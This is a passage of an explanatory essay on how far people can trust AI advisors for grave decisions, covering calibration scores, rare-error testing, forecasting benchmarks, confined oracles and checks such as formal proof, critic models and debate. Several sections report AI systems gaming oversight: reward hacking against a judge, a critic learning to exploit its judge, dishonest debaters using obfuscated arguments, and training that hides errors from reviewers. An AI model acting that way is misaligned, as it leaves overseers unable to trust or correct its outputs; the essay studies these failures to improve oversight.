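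Human approval alone was not enough, since the analyst and the commanders both accepted the false report. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. Human approval helps when the person giving it has the evidence, enough time to study it and the authority to refuse.

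Slower deployment can also reveal errors if people use the time to look for them and check enough cases to find rare ones. If a developer delays release for six months but tests only whether the system resists shutdown, a rare but dangerous error in its dosage advice will still be there at release.

Limiting what an advisor may be used for can prevent more errors, because an institution can keep it away from the questions it answers least reliably. In the first section's example, 100 novel and irreversible decisions a year led to 2.5 disasters, almost all of the total. Banning AI advice for those decisions would remove these disasters, but people deciding without it could cause others. The ban reduces the danger if people make a disastrous mistake in fewer than 2.5 per cent of the decisions, and increases it if they make more.

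In January, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled a strategy that calls for advanced AI tools for his department's three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

### How confinement can make an answer seem safer than it is

Confinement can make advice less accurate. An advisor without internet access cannot look up a drug warning that a regulator published last week, and a cap on computing power may cut a calculation short. Operators can reduce this problem by loading current documents into the isolated system, but whoever chooses the documents can leave out an important one.

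Confinement can also make readers less careful. Miller and colleagues hope that an oracle with bad goals would do little harm "in part because we would not fully trust" it. They call the approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best. A reader who hears that the system is in a secure box may trust it more, although the box is no evidence that its answers are right. Because "safe" can mean either that the system cannot act on its own or that its answers are reliable, readers can easily mistake certification of one for certification of the other.

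Even a modest loss of caution among an AI advisor's users can matter. Suppose an advisor gives 100 wrong answers a year, reviewers miss 10 per cent of them, and people act on half of those. Five wrong answers then lead to action. If a label accurately says that the advisor is confined, and this reassures people so much that reviewers miss 15 per cent and people act on 80 per cent of those, the number rises to 12, although the advisor is no worse. These figures are invented, but the example illustrates how a true statement about confinement could more than double the harm from errors.

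Promises of human control can also leave room for errors caused by AI. Several nuclear powers have made non-binding statements that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this consensus encouraging but warns that it overshadows a more complex problem. AI elsewhere in the system, including in sensors and conventional weapons platforms, may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on, so a president with sole authority to order a launch could still order one because of a false warning.

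Miller and colleagues' chess experiment could be adapted to measure false reassurance. To check whether players listen to an oracle, they propose that each player choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle recommends. Researchers could give two groups the same honest but imperfect advice and tell only one group that the program runs on a secure, isolated computer. If that group switches to bad moves more often, being told about the security is making players' decisions worse.

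## Measuring how often the advisor is wrong and whether its confidence can be trusted

Limiting an advisor's power does not prevent most of its mistakes, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it is wrong. Many AI advisors will estimate the probability that each answer is correct when asked. Accurate estimates let reviewers spend their time on the doubtful answers, but if the estimates are too high, reviewers will skip some of the answers that most need checking.

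### Calibration and two ways to score it

An advisor is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a weather forecaster in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A weak test is whether the average forecast matches the share of days with rain. Under a stricter test that the statistician Philip Dawid set in 1982, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast was *t*, for every probability *t*. If it rains half the time, a forecaster who says "90 per cent" before every dry day and "10 per cent" before every wet one passes the weak test and fails the strict one.

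Two scores are common. For N answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (n_b/N) × |average p in band b − share right in band b|. The tester sorts the answers into bands of stated confidence, such as 50 to 60 per cent, and n_b is the number of answers in band *b*.

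Suppose an advisor gives each of 1,000 answers a confidence of 99 per cent and gets 950 right. All the answers fall into one band, so the ECE is 0.99 − 0.95, or 0.04. A confidence of 99 per cent implies 10 wrong answers, but the advisor gives 50, five times as many. If it had claimed 60 per cent and been right 56 per cent of the time, the ECE would also be 0.04, but there would be only a tenth more errors than implied. The overconfidence also raises the Brier score only slightly, to 0.0491 from the 0.0475 it would be if the advisor had claimed 95 per cent for the same answers. For high-confidence advice, the ratio of actual errors to implied errors is more informative than either score.

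### Why ordinary tests cannot certify rare errors

If an error is too rare to show up in testing, testers can only estimate an upper limit on its rate. If an advisor errs with probability *p* on each question, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 representative trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A ministry that asks an advisor with that error rate 200 grave questions a year would get a wrong answer every five years on average. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

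There are few representative trials for crises and novel science. The 9,514 prompts in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark came from 151 scenarios. Different versions of one scenario are not independent trials, because a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. Even if the scenarios had agreed correct answers and a model matched all 151, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 2 per cent on its error rate. When the developer replaces the model, the old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it resembles the old one.

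An advisor can also be well calibrated on average and still fail on the hard cases, such as the 100 novel decisions among 10,000 in the first section's example. If it claims 99 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 99 per cent of the time overall, it may still get half of those 100 wrong. A tester has to grade the hard questions separately to detect this, and usually has few of them. If the advisor answers thirty hard questions without a mistake, the tester can conclude only that its error rate on such questions is probably below 10 per cent.

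Testers can look for failures by asking questions they expect the advisor to get wrong. A single failure proves that a dangerous error is possible, which may be reason enough to demand a repair. But this kind of testing doesn't measure how often the error occurs in real use, and if testers find no failures, they still learn little about how the advisor handles questions nobody thought to ask.

### Why language models are overconfident

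Part of the explanation is how developers train the models. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, prove that such a model will produce false statements even if everything in the collection is true. They argue that anyone could use a model that rarely produces falsehoods to sort true statements from false ones, so a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would sort statements wrongly. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only guess when sorting them unless it has seen them often enough. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

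Pretrained models are often well calibrated. OpenAI found this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, but its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the tests that developers compete on, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Of ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

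Training on human approval adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Developers train a second program to imitate these ratings and use it to train the model, so the model picks up the preference for confidence. But this training also makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

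The advisor's stated confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. Some evidence suggests that models contain better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside several models, nearly unrelated to the signal that determines the confidence they state. A reader who sees only the chatbot's text has no access to the accuracy signal, but when the researchers adjusted the models so that stated confidence followed it, calibration error fell substantially.

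### Calibration and abstention in 2026

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The model spent about three weeks working on them, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed 13 conjectures, most because they were already solved or badly stated, and accepted only solutions with a computer-checked proof.

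| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored, and its ECE was 0.513. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast 71 per cent of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75 per cent or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these forecasts to decide what to try next, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

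This result covers one model in one field, and the model was predicting whether it would succeed at a task, not judging a finished answer. Because the model also picked the conjectures it rated highly, some of its overconfidence probably comes from the optimizer's curse. The highest confidence band, where a reader would be most tempted to skip checking, contained only one conjecture, and the model failed to solve it. Khaitan and colleagues add that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

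Users who don't ask for a numerical confidence estimate have to go by the wording, which is a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64 per cent of the time, but answers without one were still wrong 40 per cent of the time. Some questions lacked information needed to answer them, such as a clear indication of whom or what they were about. Only 5.7 per cent of the 471 answers to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

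Models do better on short questions with known answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had frontier models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. Two models got better Brier scores than the study's human tester. Larger models and those using more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

The easiest way to track whether models admit ignorance is a test by the company Artificial Analysis, which asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) came out that November, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, ahead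 of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although the new version removed questions that had become too easy.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68 per cent correct. Since its net score is 46, it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate is roughly 70 per cent. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5's rate was about 86 per cent on an earlier edition of the test. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is only 4 per cent, but its net score is not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48 per cent of the questions correctly.

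A buyer therefore has to choose between an advisor that answers more questions correctly and one that declines more of the questions it would get wrong. About one in four of Fable's definite answers is wrong. If Argon gets 45 per cent of questions right, about one in twenty of its definite answers is wrong. For a grave decision, the second kind of advisor is usually safer, provided somebody else can handle the questions it declines.

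### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Forecasting tournaments test an advisor on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the model can't have memorised them. The human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events. ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites its 2024 Brier scores as 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and between 0.122 and 0.136 for the leading language models.

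That gap has nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and has them split each question into smaller ones. The institute warned that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and that its comparison relied on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

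Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it raised two specific objections. The superforecasters in the 2024 data worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Many of the questions also have answers in databases, such as goals scored at a World Cup, whereas decision-makers tend to ask about new situations with little data.

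It also suggested that the AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) examined this on 11 August, when the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough finished questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An advisor that repeats the market price can be well calibrated, but it gives a government no information beyond the price, and most questions a government faces have no market.

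The forecasting platform Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by having professional forecasters compete each season. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass these professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 0.26 points a question in the summer season, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment's statement that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" was therefore out of date. Even so, human professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which ended on 5 September, an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial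 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

On short-term questions about public events, a good AI forecaster is now about as reliable as the best people and much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a human forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, describes agents that read Amharic election results and Vatican newsletters to answer individual questions. The author also reports that the agents sometimes apply probability wrongly or trust their own reasoning too much, as human forecasters do.

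### What the remedies guarantee and when they fail

One remedy is to change what training rewards. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Under the Brier score, which is proper, a forecaster that believes an event has probability *q* and states *p* expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper and penalizes false near-certainty more heavily. For the advisor that claimed 99 per cent and was right 95 per cent of the time, the overclaim worsens the Brier score by 3 per cent and the logarithmic score by 21 per cent.

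*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper scoring rules for training models to forecast news events 7 to 90 days away. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, while the one trained on the Brier score was better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. A proper rule guarantees only that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. Those beliefs can still be mistaken, and developers can apply the rule only to questions whose answers become known.

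To encourage models to abstain, Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to ordinary tests: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with confidence *c* expects c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. A model whose confidence is accurate therefore scores better by abstaining when its confidence is below *t*. If *t* is 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time will still answer, and lose an average of 3 points a question. A developer can detect this overconfidence from the test scores, but a minister who gets a single answer can't tell from the model's confidence that it is too high.

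An advisor can also avoid every error by declining every question. On an edition of the Artificial Analysis test from earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. Buyers should therefore ask how many questions like theirs an advisor answers, as well as how many it gets wrong.

Developers can also correct confidence from outside. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's internal scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions held back for the purpose. Conformal prediction goes further and replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose a navy wants such sets for ships' cargoes:

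1. It collects 999 past cases in which it knows the true cargo, and scores how unlikely the advisor had thought that cargo.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as a cut-off.
3. For a new ship, it lists every type of cargo whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same mixture as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000 cases, so the list contains the true cargo at least 95 per cent of the time, however bad the advisor is. A war changes the mixture, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over ships, so the lists could be right for nearly all grain carriers and wrong for most ships with suspicious cargoes. A bad advisor produces long lists, and a list that includes both "machine tools" and "centrifuge parts" doesn't settle whether to board. A 99.9 per cent guarantee needs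 at least 999 old cases, because with fewer the method has to list every possible cargo.

The easiest check is to ask the same question several times. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a question has one correct answer and the replies differ, at least one is wrong, and a reader can notice this without any expertise. But agreement among replies doesn't guarantee that they are right. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, so the most common reply was wrong. The correct answer is 1.

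### A calibrated advisor that cannot help

A perfectly calibrated advisor may still be useless to someone making a single decision. Suppose that 3 per cent of 1,000 suspect vaccine batches are contaminated, and an advisor gives a 3 per cent chance of contamination for every batch. Its calibration error is zero, but a ministry that already knows the overall rate learns nothing that helps it decide whether to destroy a particular batch.

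Another advisor says "21 per cent" about 100 of the batches, of which 21 are contaminated, and "1 per cent" about the other 900, of which 9 are. It is just as well calibrated, but by testing only those 100 batches the ministry would find 21 of the 30 contaminated ones. The Brier score separates the two advisors, at 0.0291 and 0.0255, because it also reflects how well forecasts tell cases apart. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

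Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency, and it is 0 for both advisors. Uncertainty depends only on how common contamination is, and here it equals 0.03 × 0.97. Resolution measures how much the contamination rate differs between groups of cases that received different forecasts. It is 0 for the first advisor and 0.0036 for the second.

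Governments often need to know what will happen if they take a certain step, and an advisor with good resolution on ordinary questions may still lack it on these conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show what the step would cause. For example, attacks often follow mobilisations that did not provoke them. To study cause and effect, the institute uses a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

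The essay adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Some experts reply that a forecaster who says "95 per cent" should be wrong one time in twenty, and that these misses may amount to a single large error because all AI abilities rise together. If so, a hundred forecasts about AI are closer to one trial than to a hundred, and a few good years would be weak evidence about the next. There is even less evidence on forecasts of distant events, because researchers would have to wait decades for the results. The essay mentions one study of forecasts 25 years ahead, which included only human forecasters.

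## Checking an answer you could not have produced yourself

An advisor can be confident and wrong, so somebody has to check its answers, often a person who could not have worked them out alone. This is sometimes possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer might need years to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number, but it can multiply two candidates in an instant. There is no similarly quick way to check a forecast of how a neighbouring country will respond to a military mobilisation.

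Formal proof gives the strongest evidence that an answer is correct, followed by direct experiment, independent replication, review by critic models, debate between AI systems, and reading by an expert. The stronger methods work on fewer questions. For advice on war or public policy, usually only the last three are available.

### How much a review removes

Suppose an advisor gives 10,000 answers, 5 per cent of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of the right ones. The value of the review then depends on how many of the wrong ones the reviewer catches.

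| Share of errors caught | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Share of all answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 80% | 100 | 9,025 | 1.1% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 400 | 9,025 | 4.2% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 475 | 9,025 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If a reviewer catches a share *c* of wrong answers and accepts a share *a* of right ones, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are (1 − *c*)/*a* times the odds before review. A reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of right answers and catches 80 per cent of errors cuts the odds to about a fifth. If the same reviewer caught only 5 per cent of errors, the review would add nothing, because it would reject right and wrong answers equally often.

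Training on reviewers' verdicts can replace noticeable errors with hidden ones, as Bowkis and colleagues fear could happen in alignment research. The catch rate can then fall from 80 to 20 per cent even if the reviewer is as careful as before. The 4.2 per cent figure assumes that the advisor is still wrong 5 per cent of the time.

An institution that watches only the rejection rate can mistake this change for an improvement in the advisor, because the rate falls from 8.75 to 5.75 per cent even as the share of accepted answers that are wrong almost quadruples. The institution can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the answers under review and counting how many the reviewers find. But people will mostly plant errors they can imagine, so the measured rate is probably too high. The advisor's own past mistakes that reviewers accepted, and that were discovered only later, are better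 test cases.

### Formal proof and the question it answers

In formal proof, someone writes the claim in a language such as Lean, where every term has an exact definition, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that a computer can check. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof or trust its author, so even an unreliable AI system can supply it.

Checking a proof takes little computer time, but writing one has often taken a lot of human work. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, finished in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work on some 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write many proofs with far less human work, but people must still make sure that the theorem matches the question.

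A theorem can fail to match the question in several ways, one of which is being too weak. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by urgency, and an AI system proves that the program's output is always in the right order. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, because nobody specified that the output must include every patient.

The definitions may also leave out part of reality. Researchers had proved that the procedure Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used, and could then read some of its traffic. The proof was correct, but its model of the procedure did not cover when a device installs the key.

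Finally, the assumptions may contradict each other. If a theorem about drug doses assumes a patient who weighs both less than 40 kg and more than 60 kg, one can prove anything about that patient, including that every dose is safe.

Someone who could never have written the proof can still look for these gaps by checking whether a useless answer, such as the empty list, satisfies the formal statement, and whether at least one real case meets all its assumptions. A specialist who has not seen the original question can also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that the person who asked can compare the translation with the question. This takes time, but translation mistakes like those in the *Annals of Mathematics* audit make it worthwhile. These checks can't be used for most grave questions, such as whether to board a ship, because nobody can state them as theorems.

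### Experiment and replication

In a direct experiment, people try the recommendation on a small scale and compare the result with what happens without it, usually assigning participants at random. This doesn't require anyone to understand why the advice should work, but it can be slow and expensive. A trial needs about 3,800 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 2 to 3 per cent.

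Besides missing rare and slow harms, experiments miss errors when researchers measure a substitute for what they care about. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the beats, but a trial that counted deaths found in 1989 that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. An advisor trained on the earlier studies would have recommended the drugs, and a quick test of heartbeats would have confirmed the advice.

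Some experiments can't be run. No government can hold a trial war, and in alignment research the decisive experiment could itself cause a catastrophe. But a large answer often contains small claims that people can test. An officer can't test by experiment whether China is helping a US enemy build nuclear weapons, but can ask the AI which container holds the suspicious item and check the container number against the manifest.

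Independent replication means that another team answers the same question with its own data and methods. It costs about as much as the original work, and it exposes results that came from luck or carelessness. Psychologists who repeated 100 published studies reported in 2015 that 97 per cent of the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and each study confirms a right idea 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 5 per cent of the time. They report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent of the findings are false. If other teams repeat all 125 studies independently, they confirm 64 of the true findings and about two of the false ones, and the false share drops to about 3 per cent. But if all 45 false findings came from a fault in a database used in both the original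 and repeat studies, the other teams confirm all 45, and 41 per cent of the confirmed findings are false.

An AI system can rerun another team's code in minutes, which catches a missing file or a number that nobody can reproduce. But a rerun repeats any fault in the data, so it is a much weaker check than replicating the work with new data.

### Review by critic models

When nobody can prove or test an answer, a second AI system can look for faults in it. This critic reads the question and the answer and either agrees or lists objections. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, then decides whether to accept the answer. The critique takes little effort to produce, but checking the objections takes human time, because critics also report faults that don't exist. Suppose a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If 5 per cent of 10,000 answers are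 wrong, it objects to 1,350 answers, of which only 400, about 30 per cent, are actually wrong. Reviewers who find that most objections are baseless may stop checking them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the system it judges. In each of five pairings, a strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In one condition the strong model also defended its answer, and in the other a second copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. The researchers checked the verdicts against test results or an answer key and scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

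| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (consistent with chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (consistent with chance) |

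Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, so the critic helped it judge answers it mostly could not have produced. In all three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critique to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can only suggest that this pattern holds generally, and that nobody has tested it on questions without an answer key.

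Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. The gain came mainly from judges accepting 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong answers. Such a gain removes a larger proportion of the accepted errors when the judge already catches most wrong answers. In the earlier example, raising the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent halves the share of accepted answers that are wrong, from 1.1 to 0.55 per cent. Raising it from 20 to 30 per cent only reduces the share from 4.2 to 3.7 per cent.

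A critic may also keep the catch rate from falling during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used to track the training. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. When the same model also played a critic that earned points by defeating the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy reached 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and training without a critic.

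The rise of two percentage points is modest. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players.

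### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It works as follows:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which the opponent and the judge can read.
3. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's last statement, so the argument narrows to something small.
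4. The judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes.

In the case of the Chinese ship, one system might claim that the cargo includes centrifuge parts and point to an item on the manifest. The other might reply that the item's serial number belongs to a dairy machine. The judge could not have analysed the whole cargo but can look up one serial number.

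Debate saves the most work when an answer depends on a long chain of steps. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. If the critic can always say which half contains the error, then after ten rounds of halving the judge has to check only one step. Irving and colleagues proved a more general version. A judge with limited time who reads a single written argument can settle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes working out who wins some board games.

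The theorem assumes perfect players, and real ones may fail to find the error. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims that are hard to judge. The opponent may know that one of them is false without being able to say which, a difficulty researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. If a false argument has 100 such subclaims and the opponent can only guess which one is false, the false argument wins 99 per cent of the time.

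In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 per cent, so Alice has not established her conclusion. If she can't tell which subclaim is false either, she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong.

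But an honest prover could also lose this way, if a correct argument has 100 hard subclaims and each gets 99 per cent. The method therefore needs stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small differences in the estimates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, because without it correct answers may lose but an honest estimator can still defeat a wrong argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the honest side needs roughly no more computing power than its opponent. Nobody has established how often medical or strategic advice rests on stable arguments.

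### Whether debate helps real judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Debate helped mostly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, so part of the benefit was that they showed the judge evidence from the text.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hidden texts. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 participants had no expertise in these subjects, and about half started with a false belief about the subject.

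The judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. In a comparison group, a single AI system argued for one statement and the judge could question the system. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain. Debate therefore seems to help people who begin with a wrong belief. But 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and a health ministry could not rely on a judge who is wrong four times in ten.

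Combining several judges helped more. When groups voted after reading a debate and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate after reading it brought no further gain. Among judges who read a debate on the statement in question, 61.3 per cent were right, rising to 75 per cent among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28 per cent of the judgements met that threshold, so an institution that used this rule would have to send the rest to somebody else.

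AI judges gained much less from debate. With no particular beliefs written into its instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Elasky and colleagues' finding may explain part of this difference, since a judge that does not check the objections gains little from hearing them. A company that replaces human judges with cheap models should first test whether debate helps those models.

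### What human readers miss

The most common check is to have an expert read the answer, and it can be used on any question. The expert compares the answer with what they know, asks for sources and looks for gaps in the reasoning. This takes hours of expensive time, and it misses errors that fit the expert's own beliefs or depend on material the expert hasn't seen. In the audit of scientific claims mentioned earlier, reviewers who had only the manuscript did hardly better than chance.

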